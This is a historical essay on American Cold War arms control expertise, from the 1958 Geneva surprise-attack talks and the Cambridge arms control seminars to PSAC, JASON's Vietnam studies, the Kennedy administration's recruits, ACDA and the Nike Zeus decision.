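Governments tried to negotiate about surprise attack before anyone had worked the subject out. Eisenhower had proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air, and in July 1958 the Soviet government agreed to a conference of experts on surprise attack. A group of seven American officials and scientists prepared for it under George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist. Its members included the physicist Jerrold Zacharias and, more surprisingly, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force.

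The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) concluded in its report of 15 August that inspection alone would do little against missiles, which left too little time for a warning to be useful. It said an agreement should aim to make a massive attack "as unrewarding as possible", which would require limits on forces as well as inspection. The group doubted that talks limited to inspection could deal with the threat. Killian separately reached a similar view, advising in his *Letter From Killian to John Foster Dulles* that technical questions about surprise attack could not be separated from political and military ones.

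The delegation still went to Geneva with narrow technical instructions. The talks opened on 10 November 1958. Moscow radio reported that the chief American delegate, William Foster, had said nothing about disarmament and had insisted on the word "reducing" where the Soviet side spoke of "preventing" surprise attack. Soviet delegates wanted to discuss foreign bases and cuts in conventional forces. They offered an inspection zone reaching 800 kilometres on either side of the line dividing Europe, which Foster considered obviously inadequate. The conference ended in December without agreement.

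Foster told Dulles afterwards that the talks had not been futile. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials*, he said that the five Western delegations had agreed completely among themselves and that many of their experts had learned a great deal. He had also come to see Soviet secrecy as a military asset, because hiding a missile base protected it about as well as hardening it would. Inspection would therefore be a real sacrifice for Moscow, and most participants thought this made a second conference on the same terms useless.

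Kistiakowsky came home more worried than Foster. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, he told Eisenhower that an inspection system would reveal where American forces were and how well they were protected, which would greatly help the Soviet Union if the system then failed to give warning. He saw no way to monitor submarines. The Soviet experts were also better prepared. Kistiakowsky believed they had kept a strong group working on disarmament since 1945, and they spotted the weak points in American proposals at once. Killian asked for a sustained programme of study, and Eisenhower agreed.

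The conference's most lasting products were American papers. RAND wrote background studies for the delegation and supplied some of its staff. Wohlstetter, who served as an adviser, used the occasion to write *The Delicate Balance of Terror*.

### The Cambridge meetings of 1960

Much of the study that Killian wanted took place around Harvard and MIT. Seminars on arms limitation had been meeting in the Boston area since about 1958, but their members had very little to read. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT electronics engineer and PSAC member, thought this was because hardly anyone had done the work, not because of secrecy. In his foreword to Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), he noted that newspapers and technical journals were full of supposedly secret military information.

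Wilson (2014), in *Insiders and outsiders*, describes the new field as a mixture of two local communities, disarmament advocates and deterrence theorists. Harvard's Center for International Affairs gave the theorists a base. Robert Bowie, who ran it, had directed policy planning at the State Department and wanted the center to do the long-range research that officials needed but had no time for. He recruited Schelling, who arrived in 1959, and Henry Kissinger was associate director. McGeorge Bundy, the Harvard dean who became Kennedy's national security adviser, had helped found the center.

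The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society based near Harvard, brought the two communities together. Its journal, *Daedalus*, planned a special issue on arms control, funded by the Johnson Foundation of Racine, Wisconsin. Nine of the ten members of the editorial board worked at Harvard or MIT. On 20 and 21 May 1960 most of the contributors met at the Academy with about forty other specialists, including Wohlstetter and Rowen from RAND, to argue over the drafts. The criticism led several contributors to rewrite their papers substantially.

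The issue appeared that autumn with twenty essays and a bibliography. Herman Kahn wrote on the hazards of the arms race, the physicist Edward Teller on openness, and Senator Hubert Humphrey on how the government should organise itself for arms control, while the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm argued for unilateral disarmament. The editors had chosen contributors to represent American points of view because they thought any treaty would have to satisfy American policy advisers and the Senate. Gerald Holton, the journal's editor, thought that nobody could have assembled such a collection a year earlier. Kennedy later called the issue the "Bible" on the subject, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Arms Control, Disarmament and National Security*.

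Between the May conference and publication, many of the same people spent part of the summer in a study group on arms control in Cambridge. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Endless Summer* (2012), names Schelling, Wiesner, Rowen, Hans Bethe and the physicist Victor Weisskopf among them. The Academy printed the working papers cheaply, and few people have read them since. In one discussion Schelling said that an arms race might have no limit if both sides were building forces to strike pre-emptively, but might level off if both were building forces to retaliate. Roger Fisher, a Harvard lawyer, argued that vague rules can restrain people better than exact ones, and that a single country could create a norm by behaving consistently. Krepon counts only two women among the participants listed in the book that followed, and the rest were white men.

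In the autumn Schelling and his young collaborator Morton Halperin took draft chapters of *Strategy and Arms Control* to a new Harvard-MIT seminar. David Atkinson, the Center's historian, writes in Epicenter's *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control* that Harvard, MIT and the Ford Foundation supported the work. Bundy, Rowen and three other members of the seminar soon took posts under Kennedy. Schelling recalled that officials had the book within two weeks of the inauguration.

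### Arms control, disarmament and superiority

Two of the three standard books of 1961 came out of these meetings. Schelling and Halperin wrote one, a short general argument. Donald Brennan, a mathematician at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, expanded the *Daedalus* issue he had edited into the other, *Arms Control, Disarmament, and National Security*. The Australian scholar Hedley Bull wrote the third, *The Control of the Arms Race*, in London for the Institute for Strategic Studies. Like the Americans, Bull doubted that abolishing weapons would by itself bring peace.

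Schelling and Halperin defined arms control to include anything two potential enemies did to make war less likely, the competition cheaper or the fighting less violent, with or without a treaty. In *Heroes of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), Krepon calls their book the most important in the field and points out that it describes no final stage at which the problem goes away, because people cannot forget how to make the bomb.

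Disarmers judged each measure by whether it moved the world toward the final goal of having no weapons, and governments likewise defended limited agreements as steps toward that goal. Schelling's *Daedalus* essay, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, attacks this habit. A measure against surprise attack is meant to keep a nuclear force safe, so he did not see how it could honestly be called a step toward abolishing that force. It might also cost money, whereas people expected disarmament to save money.

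Advocates of superiority judged a measure by whether it put the United States ahead. Schelling replied that both countries could lose at once, so a Soviet gain was not always an American loss. If both gave up some of their ability to launch a surprise attack, both might be safer. They would not have to trust each other, and Schelling thought an agreement would be easier to reach if they openly admitted their distrust. He pointed to ancient despots who had kept the peace by exchanging hostages and drinking from the same glass.

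He acknowledged that a reconnaissance satellite might mainly warn a defender, making war less likely, or mainly find targets for an attacker, and that this could change within a year. Experts would disagree about such questions, the public would have trouble following them, and a treaty might be out of date by the time anyone signed it. He therefore expected informal restraint to matter as much as treaties, and gave the example of the pause in nuclear testing, which had held since 1958 without a formal agreement.

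### Objections from the disarmers

The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz called Schelling and his colleagues the "new civilian militarists", people who applied logic puzzles to questions of life and death and had an interest in maintaining the balance of terror. The mathematician Anatol Rapoport made a longer case against them in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). In his review of the book, Schelling reduced it to two claims, that strategic thinking is bad and that game theory is to blame.

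Horowitz and Rapoport's objection about game theory was weak. Schelling had spent perhaps a hundred hours with the standard textbook, but he arrived at the idea of stability only after his game had failed to produce the result he wanted. Their moral objection was more serious. Schelling accepted that his case for weapons that could kill only civilians was also a case for making those weapons more destructive. His defense was that he wanted deterrence to work in both directions so that there would be no war.

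The arms controllers also had answers to the disarmers. They usually argued that nobody could verify complete disarmament and that the first country to rearm would have a large advantage, as Wilson explains in the Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025). In the *Daedalus* issue, Brennan conceded that unilateral disarmament might keep Americans physically alive but argued that their political system would probably not survive. Wiesner, who was closer to the disarmers than most of the strategists were, also thought that neither country could safely disarm alone.

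The rearmament argument is strong against cuts to very low numbers, where twenty hidden missiles could be decisive, but much weaker against cuts from thousands to hundreds. The strategists also had no good reply to the worry that deterrence would have to work in every crisis, indefinitely, with both countries' populations at stake. Their theory could make each crisis less dangerous, but it offered no way to end the reliance on deterrence. Wilson adds that their arguments suited the weapons laboratories and contractors many of them worked with.

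### Where "stability" came from

Wilson traces the idea of stability to economics, whereas strategists have usually treated it as following from the logic of nuclear weapons. Schelling trained in the 1940s as a Keynesian economist, building models in which national income and spending adjust to each other until they settle. Economists test such models for stability by drawing two curves and checking which crosses the other from below. Schelling published a graph of this kind in 1947, and the economist Paul Samuelson named another of Schelling's graphs the "Schelling diagram". The 1958 paper on surprise attack applies the same test to the two sides' chances of a mistaken attack. It also borrows the Keynesian term "multiplier", which describes how a dollar of investment raises national income by more than a dollar.

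The word "stability" then spread quickly. Schelling's paper reached RAND in the spring of 1958. Wohlstetter had argued for protected bombers for years without using the term, but in a lecture that May he questioned the "stability of the balance of terror". In September he wrote on a draft that the balance was "unstable", crossed the word out, and added a sentence about the ingenuity needed to devise "a stable equilibrium". By December Schelling, now at RAND himself, was defining stability as each side's ability to strike back after an attack. Kaufmann, Brodie and Kissinger soon used the word too.

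Wilson's evidence for the Keynesian origin is convincing, although Schelling himself never acknowledged a connection. His further suggestion, that strategists attached the word to policies they already favoured, fits Wohlstetter's edits well but fits the preparations for Geneva less neatly. In August 1958, months before Schelling or Wohlstetter published the same connection, Kistiakowsky's group had defined stability as freedom from the threat of surprise attack and said that it depended heavily on how vulnerable a country's retaliatory forces were. It is unclear whether the group had seen Schelling's paper. In any case, an idea borrowed from economics can still be right about missiles, and the difference between 10 surviving weapons and 80 does not depend on where the idea came from.

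The economic origin matters more for what it may have led Schelling to believe. An economist who assumes that an economy is stable expects it to recover from a shock. During the Berlin crisis of July 1961, Schelling advised the White House that if Kennedy used nuclear weapons at all, he should use a few to show Soviet leaders that the risk of general war was growing. Wilson attributes Schelling's confidence in limited use to a Keynesian faith that a stable system will absorb a blow. This is an inference about Schelling's state of mind, so it is harder to prove than his borrowing from economics. But calculations about missile silos do not show that two governments would calm down after a nuclear explosion.

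Wiesner meant something different by stability. He had trained as an engineer of control systems, which measure and correct their own errors. According to CISAC's *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability*, a summary of a talk by Wilson, Wiesner wanted to stabilise the arms race itself through comprehensive agreements that the two governments would keep adjusting. That would have required years of cooperation between Washington and Moscow. The strategists' version required much less cooperation, since each country could begin by protecting its own missiles.

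## Scientific advisers with security clearances

Wiesner and Bethe, who took part in the Cambridge meetings of 1960, also advised the White House on secret programmes. They belonged to a small group of scientists who held security clearances and spent part of each year advising the government while keeping their jobs at universities or companies. Officials who knew the secrets usually had a budget or a programme to defend. Professors could speak more freely, but without a clearance they often lacked the data to prove an official wrong. Cleared outsiders had the data and could return to their regular jobs if their advice was unwelcome.

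### The President's Science Advisory Committee

Truman set up a committee of science advisers in 1951 but placed it inside the Office of Defense Mobilization, well away from his own office. On 21 November 1957, seven weeks after Sputnik, Eisenhower moved it into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), with Killian as its first chairman.

Until then Eisenhower had heard about nuclear testing mainly from people who wanted it to continue. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons laboratories, brought Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence to the White House in June 1957. They told Eisenhower that a few more years of tests would let them build bombs with almost no radioactive fallout. He had no scientists of his own who had seen the same secret data and could say whether cleaner bombs were a good enough reason to refuse a test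 ban.

The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) gave Eisenhower scientific advice independent of the Atomic Energy Commission. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger 2011) describes how Bethe and Rabi used their places on PSAC to push him toward a test ban and a more moderate nuclear strategy. In April 1958 Killian reported the committee's view that a halt to testing would preserve an American technical lead for a few years. That summer the government sent scientists to Geneva to discuss with Soviet experts how to detect tests. Technical analysis could not settle whether a ban was wise, and several PSAC members wanted one for largely nontechnical reasons. But with PSAC advising Eisenhower, Strauss could no longer present his commission's preferences as technical facts.

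The committee had influence only while the president wanted its advice. Johnson was less involved in science than Eisenhower and Kennedy had been, and under Nixon a few advisers publicly opposed two projects he favoured, a missile defence system and a supersonic airliner. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973. According to Bridger, later advisers more often had military or industrial backgrounds, and officials often expected them to approve whatever the administration had decided.

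### JASON

In January 1960 about twenty physicists, mostly theorists, formed a group to advise the government on nuclear problems. Many had worked on the wartime bomb project or studied under people who had. Mildred Goldberger, the wife of one of the founders, named the group JASON after the hero of Greek myth.

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded the Jason group of scientific advisers, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre under contract to the Pentagon, administered it. In *An Insider's Account*, Seymour Deitchman recalls that in the 1960s, when he was on the institute's staff, ARPA set aside one sum for the whole year's work. Officials briefed the members at a few meetings during the academic year, and the members then decided what to study over about six weeks that summer. The Pentagon could in principle have stopped a study by refusing the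 necessary briefings, but Deitchman never knew it to turn down a topic.

JASON's management chooses new members, who can stay as long as they like. The Pentagon picks most of its other scientific advisers itself, often from the defence industry, according to the science writer Ann Finkbeiner (2011) in *JASON past, present, and future*. She wrote that JASON had 30 to 40 members and received more requests than it could accept. It took only specific questions that it could answer with technical arguments, and declined to advise on policy or do social science.

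Missile defence was one of the problems that first drew busy young physicists to JASON. In early studies, members examined whether a satellite could detect a missile launch by its heat, and whether a country could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in an underground cavern. Members also enjoyed learning new subjects together, which some compared to being back in graduate school. The pay was $850 a day in 2004, about a tenth of what they could have earned from industry. The summer work took time from research and family, and by 1964 Marvin Goldberger was worrying about how to keep people involved.

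### The sensor barrier

JASON turned toward Vietnam as the war grew. In early 1966 Kistiakowsky, Zacharias and other scientists around Harvard and MIT were looking for a way to scale the war down. JASON members in California were planning a study of the supply routes from North Vietnam, and the two groups worked together that summer. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara agreed to the study and asked the scientists to consider a fence across the routes.

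Their first report, in August 1966, concluded that American bombing had had no measurable effect on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. China and the Soviet Union were replacing what the bombs destroyed. Kistiakowsky hoped a barrier would give McNamara an alternative to the bombing.

The barrier was mostly a field of mines and sensors, with aircraft on call. For the part meant to stop soldiers on foot, the scientists proposed a strip of perhaps 500 square kilometres, sown with 50,000 small mines per square kilometre and resown every thirty days. The mines could blow off a foot. Microphones would pick up the sound of tiny noisemaking charges, and aircraft would then attack. The main weapon was a container holding about 600 bomblets packed with steel pellets. The scientists chose it because it killed over a wide area, which made up for not knowing exactly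 where the targets were. Along the roads, microphones a mile apart would detect trucks. The design used equipment that the services already had or would soon have, so that the barrier could start working within about a year.

The group estimated that the system would detect almost everything moving on the roads and well-used trails and destroy about three moving targets in ten, and it assumed that the North Vietnamese would not keep accepting such losses. The report listed several countermeasures, including decoys, moving the sensors and firing into the minefield to set off false alarms, but the group did not work out how much these would reduce the system's effect or include them in the estimate. Robert Ginsburgh, a National Security Council staff member who wanted more bombing, complained that the group had judged the bombing much more severely than its own barrier, and he was right. Deitchman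 recalls that the scientists told McNamara in person that the barrier had about a one in twenty chance of success. If so, they were franker with him in person than in the report.

McNamara approved the barrier project in September 1966, after a meeting at Zacharias's summer house on Cape Cod. Kistiakowsky agreed to advise the general in charge only after McNamara assured him that he would try to use a successful barrier to end the bombing of North Vietnam. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, suspected that some of the project's backers hoped for this outcome, which he thought completely unrealistic. By 1967 McNamara was telling Kistiakowsky that policy could not change until the barrier had proved militarily effective.

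The bombing continued, and engineers from military laboratories and defence companies gradually took over the work. In early 1968 American forces used the sensors around Khe Sanh, a besieged Marine base, to find North Vietnamese troops and direct artillery and bombs onto them. Deitchman thinks the sensors helped greatly to end the siege. Kistiakowsky had promoted the equipment as a substitute for bombing, but in his view it had become a way to aim the bombs, and he resigned quietly from government service. He had hesitated to take the advisory post because he expected to lose the freedom to speak on Vietnam policy. The post let him press his views on McNamara in private, but he could not decide how the Pentagon used the equipment.

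### The study of nuclear weapons in Vietnam

Some members refused to work on the barrier. One of them was the physicist Freeman Dyson. In *What is JASON?* (2003), he recalls hearing a senior officer suggest at a party, probably in spring 1966, that the Americans could "toss in a nuke" now and then to confuse the enemy. Dyson could not tell whether the officer was joking. He and three other members, Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright, decided to work out what would happen if the United States did it.

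Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967), in *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, considered only attacks on military targets within the theatre of war. They found that the Americans had enough firepower but struggled to find enemy troops, who moved in small groups under forest cover. In one American exercise, the crew of a reconnaissance plane flew eight times over targets that included infantry, artillery and trucks, and found none of them. War games at RAND and another contractor had made nuclear weapons look more useful, because the players committed large forces to intense battles within days. Dyson and his colleagues estimated that any of these games would end in stalemate if it ran long enough.

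"Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia" estimated that nuclear explosions could block forest trails by knocking down trees, but that determined crews could reopen most of the roads in about a month. Further strikes would then do little because the trees would already be down. The paper equated one nuclear weapon with about twelve ordinary bombing sorties, so replacing the whole bombing campaign against North Vietnam would take about 3,000 weapons a year.

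American troops were much better targets for nuclear weapons than enemy troops were. They were concentrated in 14 bases containing about 70 areas full of men, vehicles and stores. If the Soviet Union or China supplied their allies with about 100 ten-kiloton weapons, a coordinated attack could nearly destroy American fighting power in Vietnam. The study concluded that using nuclear weapons first would bring no decisive advantage and would do serious military harm if the enemy could respond with nuclear weapons.

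The four left ethics out of their report on purpose. Weinberg explains in *What is JASON?* that moral arguments would have made readers doubt the writers' impartiality. He also admits that the conclusions were more or less what the four had expected, and that he would not have helped write the report had he expected different ones. This does not make the analysis wrong, and much of it rests on evidence that an officer could check. But their motives affected which question they asked, as with the barrier, and a Pentagon reader could not have learned this from the text.

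The study's effect is unclear. Dyson remembers no official reaction. Deitchman heard no more talk of nuclear weapons after he returned to the Pentagon in the autumn of 1966, and he infers that McNamara had ended it, though he warns that his memory may be unreliable. But in February 1968 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for a look at nuclear options at Khe Sanh. According to Bridger, most scholars think that Johnson and McNamara firmly opposed using the weapons anyway. The study's most likely effect is the modest one Dyson hoped for, which was to give military arguments to officials who already opposed using them.

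### Protests against the members

The Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that newspapers published in 1971, revealed JASON's part in the barrier. In June 1972 the physicist Murray Gell-Mann tried to give a series of lectures at the Collège de France in Paris, where protesters questioned him about JASON and the bombing. Physics Today reported that he had come to discuss physics, and that college administrators escorted him to the street the next day. Science for the People's *European Confrontation Spoils Jason's Summer Vacation* (1972) gives the protesters' version, that a group of scientific workers threw him out.

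Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who had contributed to studies supporting the SALT agreements, had to abandon a seminar in Rome. At a summer school in Corsica, he offered to discuss JASON at any time after his first lecture but refused to denounce it. The school closed a week early. At Columbia University, which had five JASON members, demonstrators picketed the physics building every Wednesday and occupied it for four days in April. They also held a 24-hour vigil at the apartment building of the physicist Henry Foley, who received anonymous abusive letters.

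The protesters who wanted members to resign had a serious complaint. JASON had been inventive and active in advising the Pentagon on the war, as a letter in Physics Today's *Protestors vs Jason* put it in 1973. But the critics also had incomplete information. The titles of JASON reports were public even when the texts were secret, so a report against using nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia looked from its title like a plan for using them. Dyson later recalled that this caused trouble with colleagues in France and Italy. Weinberg could not explain what the report contained until the government declassified it in the early 2000s.

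Secrecy also kept useful work from people who might have acted on it. The four authors had drawn on a large Army study of limited war that included a history of colonial wars. The historians had concluded that an imperial power usually lost when it spent most of its resources on fighting, and usually won when it spent more on improving people's lives. Dyson saw no military reason to classify this and thought publishing it might have changed American strategy. That seems optimistic, given how little effect JASON's reports on the bombing had, but outside critics of the war could at least have used the findings.

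### Independence and its limits

JASON survived by finding other customers. In the 1970s it began working for the Navy, the Central Intelligence Agency and the new Department of Energy, and it added scientists from other fields. By 2011 only half its members were physicists. A JASON study in 1995 concluded that experts could judge nuclear weapons reliable without exploding them, which cleared the way for President Clinton to sign a treaty banning all nuclear tests.

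Having several sponsors also made it easier to refuse one. Around 2001 ARPA, by then called DARPA, told JASON to admit three people. JASON replied that they did not meet its standards, and DARPA ended the relationship. DARPA had supplied nearly half the group's budget and was the channel for the rest, so JASON would have closed if a more senior Pentagon office had not taken over. The members could refuse because none of them depended on JASON for a living.

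In 2019 the Pentagon cancelled its contract with JASON. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains American nuclear weapons, agreed to support the group for a year. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that members of Congress asked for a permanent solution. Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year* describes a further extension of the $5 million deal while the Pentagon worked to restore its old arrangement. The NNSA also sponsored JASON's most recent public study, in 2026.

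That study concerned the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, known as pits. Congress ordered it and the NNSA paid for it. The NNSA had a large stake in the answer, because it often cites the ageing of pits to justify a multi-billion-dollar programme to make new ones. In its summary, dated 25 March, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes so far do not call present weapons performance into question. JASON also recommended establishing the capacity to make pits, in case ageing causes problems later.

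The NNSA at first released this unclassified summary entirely blacked out, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores*. The full text came out in August. The same organisation, which opposes the programme, argued in *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) that the findings cast doubt on the need for new pits. JASON had given its sponsor an unwelcome answer, as the arrangement is supposed to allow. The public learned of it because Congress had asked the question and outside groups knew that a summary existed. Scientists without clearances still cannot check the conclusions, because the two-page summary omits the measurements behind them.

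## How the Kennedy administration recruited the experts

The scientists on PSAC and in JASON gave advice part-time and left decisions to officials. In 1961 a number of strategists and scientists became officials. They wrote the budget papers and negotiating positions that outsiders had only been able to comment on, and they had to defend this work against the armed services, Congress and one another.

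### From Cambridge to Washington

Although John F. Kennedy was a Harvard graduate and a senator from Massachusetts, the Harvard law professor Abram Chayes (1964) recalled that Kennedy had little support at the university in 1956. That changed in 1958, when Earl Latham, a visiting lecturer in government, organised an unofficial group of professors to prepare positions for him. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Professors Serve as Advisers To Sen. Kennedy* (1959) describes the group as working on public issues in general. The group helped Kennedy more by introducing him to people in Cambridge than by developing a policy on missiles.

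The arms control seminar that Harvard and MIT ran in the autumn of 1960 was more directly connected with nuclear policy. Besides Bundy and Rowen, the administration recruited the economists Walt Rostow and Carl Kaysen from it, as well as Chayes, who became the State Department's legal adviser.

Paul Nitze had directed policy planning at the State Department under Truman, and in 1960 he first backed Hubert Humphrey for the Democratic nomination. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, the day after the election he delivered a report on strategy that Kennedy had requested. Kennedy then offered him a choice of three posts. Nitze turned down national security adviser because he thought the job unimportant, though Bundy, Kennedy's second choice, made it one of the most influential in Washington. Nitze asked to be deputy secretary of defense, but Robert McNamara, the incoming secretary,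 insisted on choosing his own deputy. Nitze instead ran the Pentagon's Office of International Security Affairs, which handled military questions involving foreign governments.

| Person | Previous post | New post | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGeorge Bundy | Dean at Harvard | National security adviser | 1961 |
| Walt Rostow | Professor at MIT | Bundy's deputy, then head of policy planning at the State Department | 1961 |
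| Carl Kaysen | Professor of economics at Harvard | Bundy's staff, then his deputy | 1961 |
| Jerome Wiesner | Professor at MIT and member of PSAC | President's science adviser | 1961 |
| Paul Nitze | Foreign policy research in Washington | Assistant secretary of defense for international security affairs | 1961 |
| Charles Hitch | Head of economics at RAND | Comptroller of the Defense Department | 1961 |
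| Henry Rowen | Economist at RAND | Nitze's deputy | 1961 |
| Alain Enthoven | Economist at RAND until 1960, then a Pentagon research office | Head of systems analysis under Hitch | 1961 |
| John McNaughton | Professor of law at Harvard | Arms control deputy in Nitze's office | 1961 |
| Jack Ruina | Pentagon research office, earlier a professor of engineering | Director of ARPA | 1961 |
| Herbert York | Chief scientist of ARPA | Director of defense research and engineering | 1958 |
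| Morton Halperin | Harvard, where he worked with Schelling | Office of International Security Affairs | 1966 |

York, Ruina and Enthoven were all working in the Pentagon before Kennedy's inauguration, and York left a few months after it. Eisenhower's government had begun hiring such experts after Sputnik. Kennedy hired more of them at once and gave them posts closer to the president. Halperin arrived under Johnson and later worked on the American position for SALT.

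Kennedy also dismantled much of Eisenhower's formal committee system for national security, which a Senate subcommittee had criticised as slow and cumbersome. With fewer committees, direct access to the president mattered more. The Harvard Crimson's *Cheever Praises Kennedy Aides* reported that a Harvard instructor who admired the new advisers still worried in March 1961 that so many special assistants would come between Kennedy and his secretary of state. That September, an officer on the Joint Staff briefly profiled Kaysen for a general. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum for General Parker* (1961) records that Kaysen, after about a month at the White House, was already said to have "considerable status and influence".

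### McNamara's analysts

McNamara was president of the Ford Motor Company before joining the administration. He had worked on the statistics of strategic bombing during the Second World War and believed that careful calculation could settle most disputes. Nitze once complained to him that scientists were giving conflicting advice on how to place sensors to detect nuclear tests. McNamara told him to write fifty important issues on cards, gather the experts on each, and make fifty decisions. Nitze did so, and later admitted that several of the decisions were wrong.

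Hitch suited McNamara well. In 1960 Hitch and a RAND colleague, Roland McKean, had published a book that treated defence as a problem of getting the most out of limited resources. As comptroller, Hitch rebuilt the Pentagon's budget on that principle. The Army, Navy and Air Force had each prepared their own budgets, which made it hard to see whether an Air Force bomber and a Navy submarine were doing the same job. Hitch's office grouped forces by purpose, such as nuclear retaliation or conventional war, and projected the cost of each group several years ahead, including operating costs.

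The new method allowed comparisons that the services had little reason to make. In September 1961, McNamara calculated in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* that the five-year cost of one wing of B-52 bombers, with their tankers and missiles, would pay for 250 Minuteman missiles in silos or six Polaris missile submarines. He therefore refused the Air Force more B-52s. His reasoning came directly from the RAND base study. Bombers were concentrated on a few airfields and needed warning to survive, so commanders would have to launch them early, but they could hold back missiles in silos and submarines.

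Kennedy's own staff were impressed. General Maxwell Taylor, his military adviser, summarised their review of the defence budget in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* (1961), and called the difference from the previous year's budget "literally revolutionary". The memorandum also shows a limit of the method. McNamara wanted 14 Army divisions and several reviewers wanted 16, and nobody could produce a calculation to decide between them. The number of divisions needed was much harder to work out than the number of nuclear targets, because it depended on how many small wars might break out at once, whether the allies would raise more troops, and how Soviet leaders would interpret a reduction.

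Many officers resented the analysts, most of whom had never commanded anything. According to the OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, by the later 1960s "systems analysis" had become a term that provoked hostility.

### Schelling's substitute

The Pentagon also offered Schelling the arms control post in Nitze's office. He declined and recommended John McNaughton, a friend from their time on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe. McNaughton protested that he knew nothing about arms control. Schelling replied that he knew the subject and would teach him.

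McNaughton learned quickly. He became the department's general counsel in 1962 and took over Nitze's office in 1964, where he helped to design the bombing of North Vietnam. Schelling stayed at Harvard as a consultant. McNaughton, who had been something like a student of his, could ask him questions from the Pentagon and act on the answers.

David Atkinson writes in Epicenter that one can rarely trace the influence of academic research on an administration as directly as with Schelling and Halperin's book, which reached officials within two weeks of the inauguration. The timing is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because several of the officials had argued over the draft chapters a few months earlier, so the book mostly gave them a reference for ideas they already held. Its effect on people who had not been in the seminar is harder to establish.

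### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

As senators, Kennedy and Humphrey had both called for a separate arms control agency. Eisenhower's State Department set up a small Disarmament Administration in 1960. James Goodby, in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, describes it as essentially a response to Kennedy's criticism. After his inauguration, Kennedy asked John McCloy, a Republican lawyer who had governed the American zone of occupied Germany, to advise him on disarmament and design a stronger agency.

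McCloy studied the question for five months and recommended a new, larger agency with more authority. On 29 June 1961 Kennedy sent Congress a bill to create it. Supporters hoped for peace, but they were also dissatisfied with how the United States had prepared for negotiations. In a speech to the Senate, *Creation of U.S. Agency for Arms Control and Disarmament*, Muskie (1961) blamed Soviet resistance to inspection for most of the lack of progress but conceded that American negotiators had often been disorganised and badly prepared. The American delegation to the 1958 conference on surprise attack fits that description. Congress passed the bill by large majorities, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) was established on 26 September.

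Kennedy had proposed the name "Disarmament Agency for World Peace and Security". Congress added arms control to the name, which then covered two different aims. In his *Letter to the President of the Senate*, Kennedy (1961) looked forward to a world in which disarmament was the accepted condition, but few of the Cambridge strategists expected to see such a world. They wanted an agency mainly for research, preparation and negotiators who knew the subject.

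The director was the president's principal adviser on disarmament and could go to him directly, but he also worked under the secretary of state and had to keep the secretary informed of any advice he gave the president. Kennedy promised him a seat at National Security Council meetings on disarmament. The agency could do research and prepare and conduct negotiations, but only a treaty or a further act of Congress could commit the country to reduce its forces. The founding law, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-297* (1961), authorised $10 million, about the price of two Minuteman missiles, to start the agency.

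William Foster, who had led the American delegation on surprise attack, became director of ACDA, with the lawyer Adrian Fisher as his deputy. They took over the State Department's disarmament staff and recruited scientists, which the State Department did not have. Goodby, who joined the staff in 1961, thinks that without ACDA Kennedy would probably have put off the key decisions on a test ban until a second term. He is not a neutral witness, because he worked on the negotiations, but he gives specific evidence, including the draft treaties the agency wrote before anyone expected Moscow to accept one.

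ACDA nevertheless had weaknesses that good staff could not fix. It was tiny compared with the State and Defense departments, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission, which all had their own priorities and a say in any agreement. When the State Department's disarmament specialists moved to ACDA, the department also lost most of its advocates of a test ban. ACDA had no control over weapons programmes, so it could propose limits on a missile but could not stop the Pentagon from buying it. It had influence only as long as a president wanted its advice. After Nixon won re-election in 1972, his administration took steps to reduce the agency's budget and standing, according to Michael Krepon's *ACDA*, and appointed a director who was sceptical of arms control.

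### Nike Zeus and Minuteman

Two decisions about weapons better show what the recruits could achieve. In autumn 1961 McNamara proposed to start building the Nike Zeus missile defence system around six American cities for about $3.6 billion. He argued that it would complicate Soviet planning, protect against an accidental launch, and answer any Soviet boast of having a defence.

Some of the White House reviewers, a group that included Bundy and Wiesner, opposed him because the system could not cope with missiles that carried good decoys, which the Soviet Union could build before Nike Zeus was ready. The reviewers also expected the programme to grow from six cities to at least 29 cities and $15 billion, because no politician could explain to the cities left out why they had no protection. They argued, as Wohlstetter and Schelling had since 1958, that deterrence depended on the survival of the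 retaliatory force rather than on protecting cities. Kennedy did not deploy the system.

Schelling later said that his Harvard colleagues' contacts with McNamara's subordinates had helped turn McNamara against missile defence, according to The Harvard Crimson. If so, McNamara changed his mind after 1961, because that year he still supported missile defence and the opposition came from the White House.

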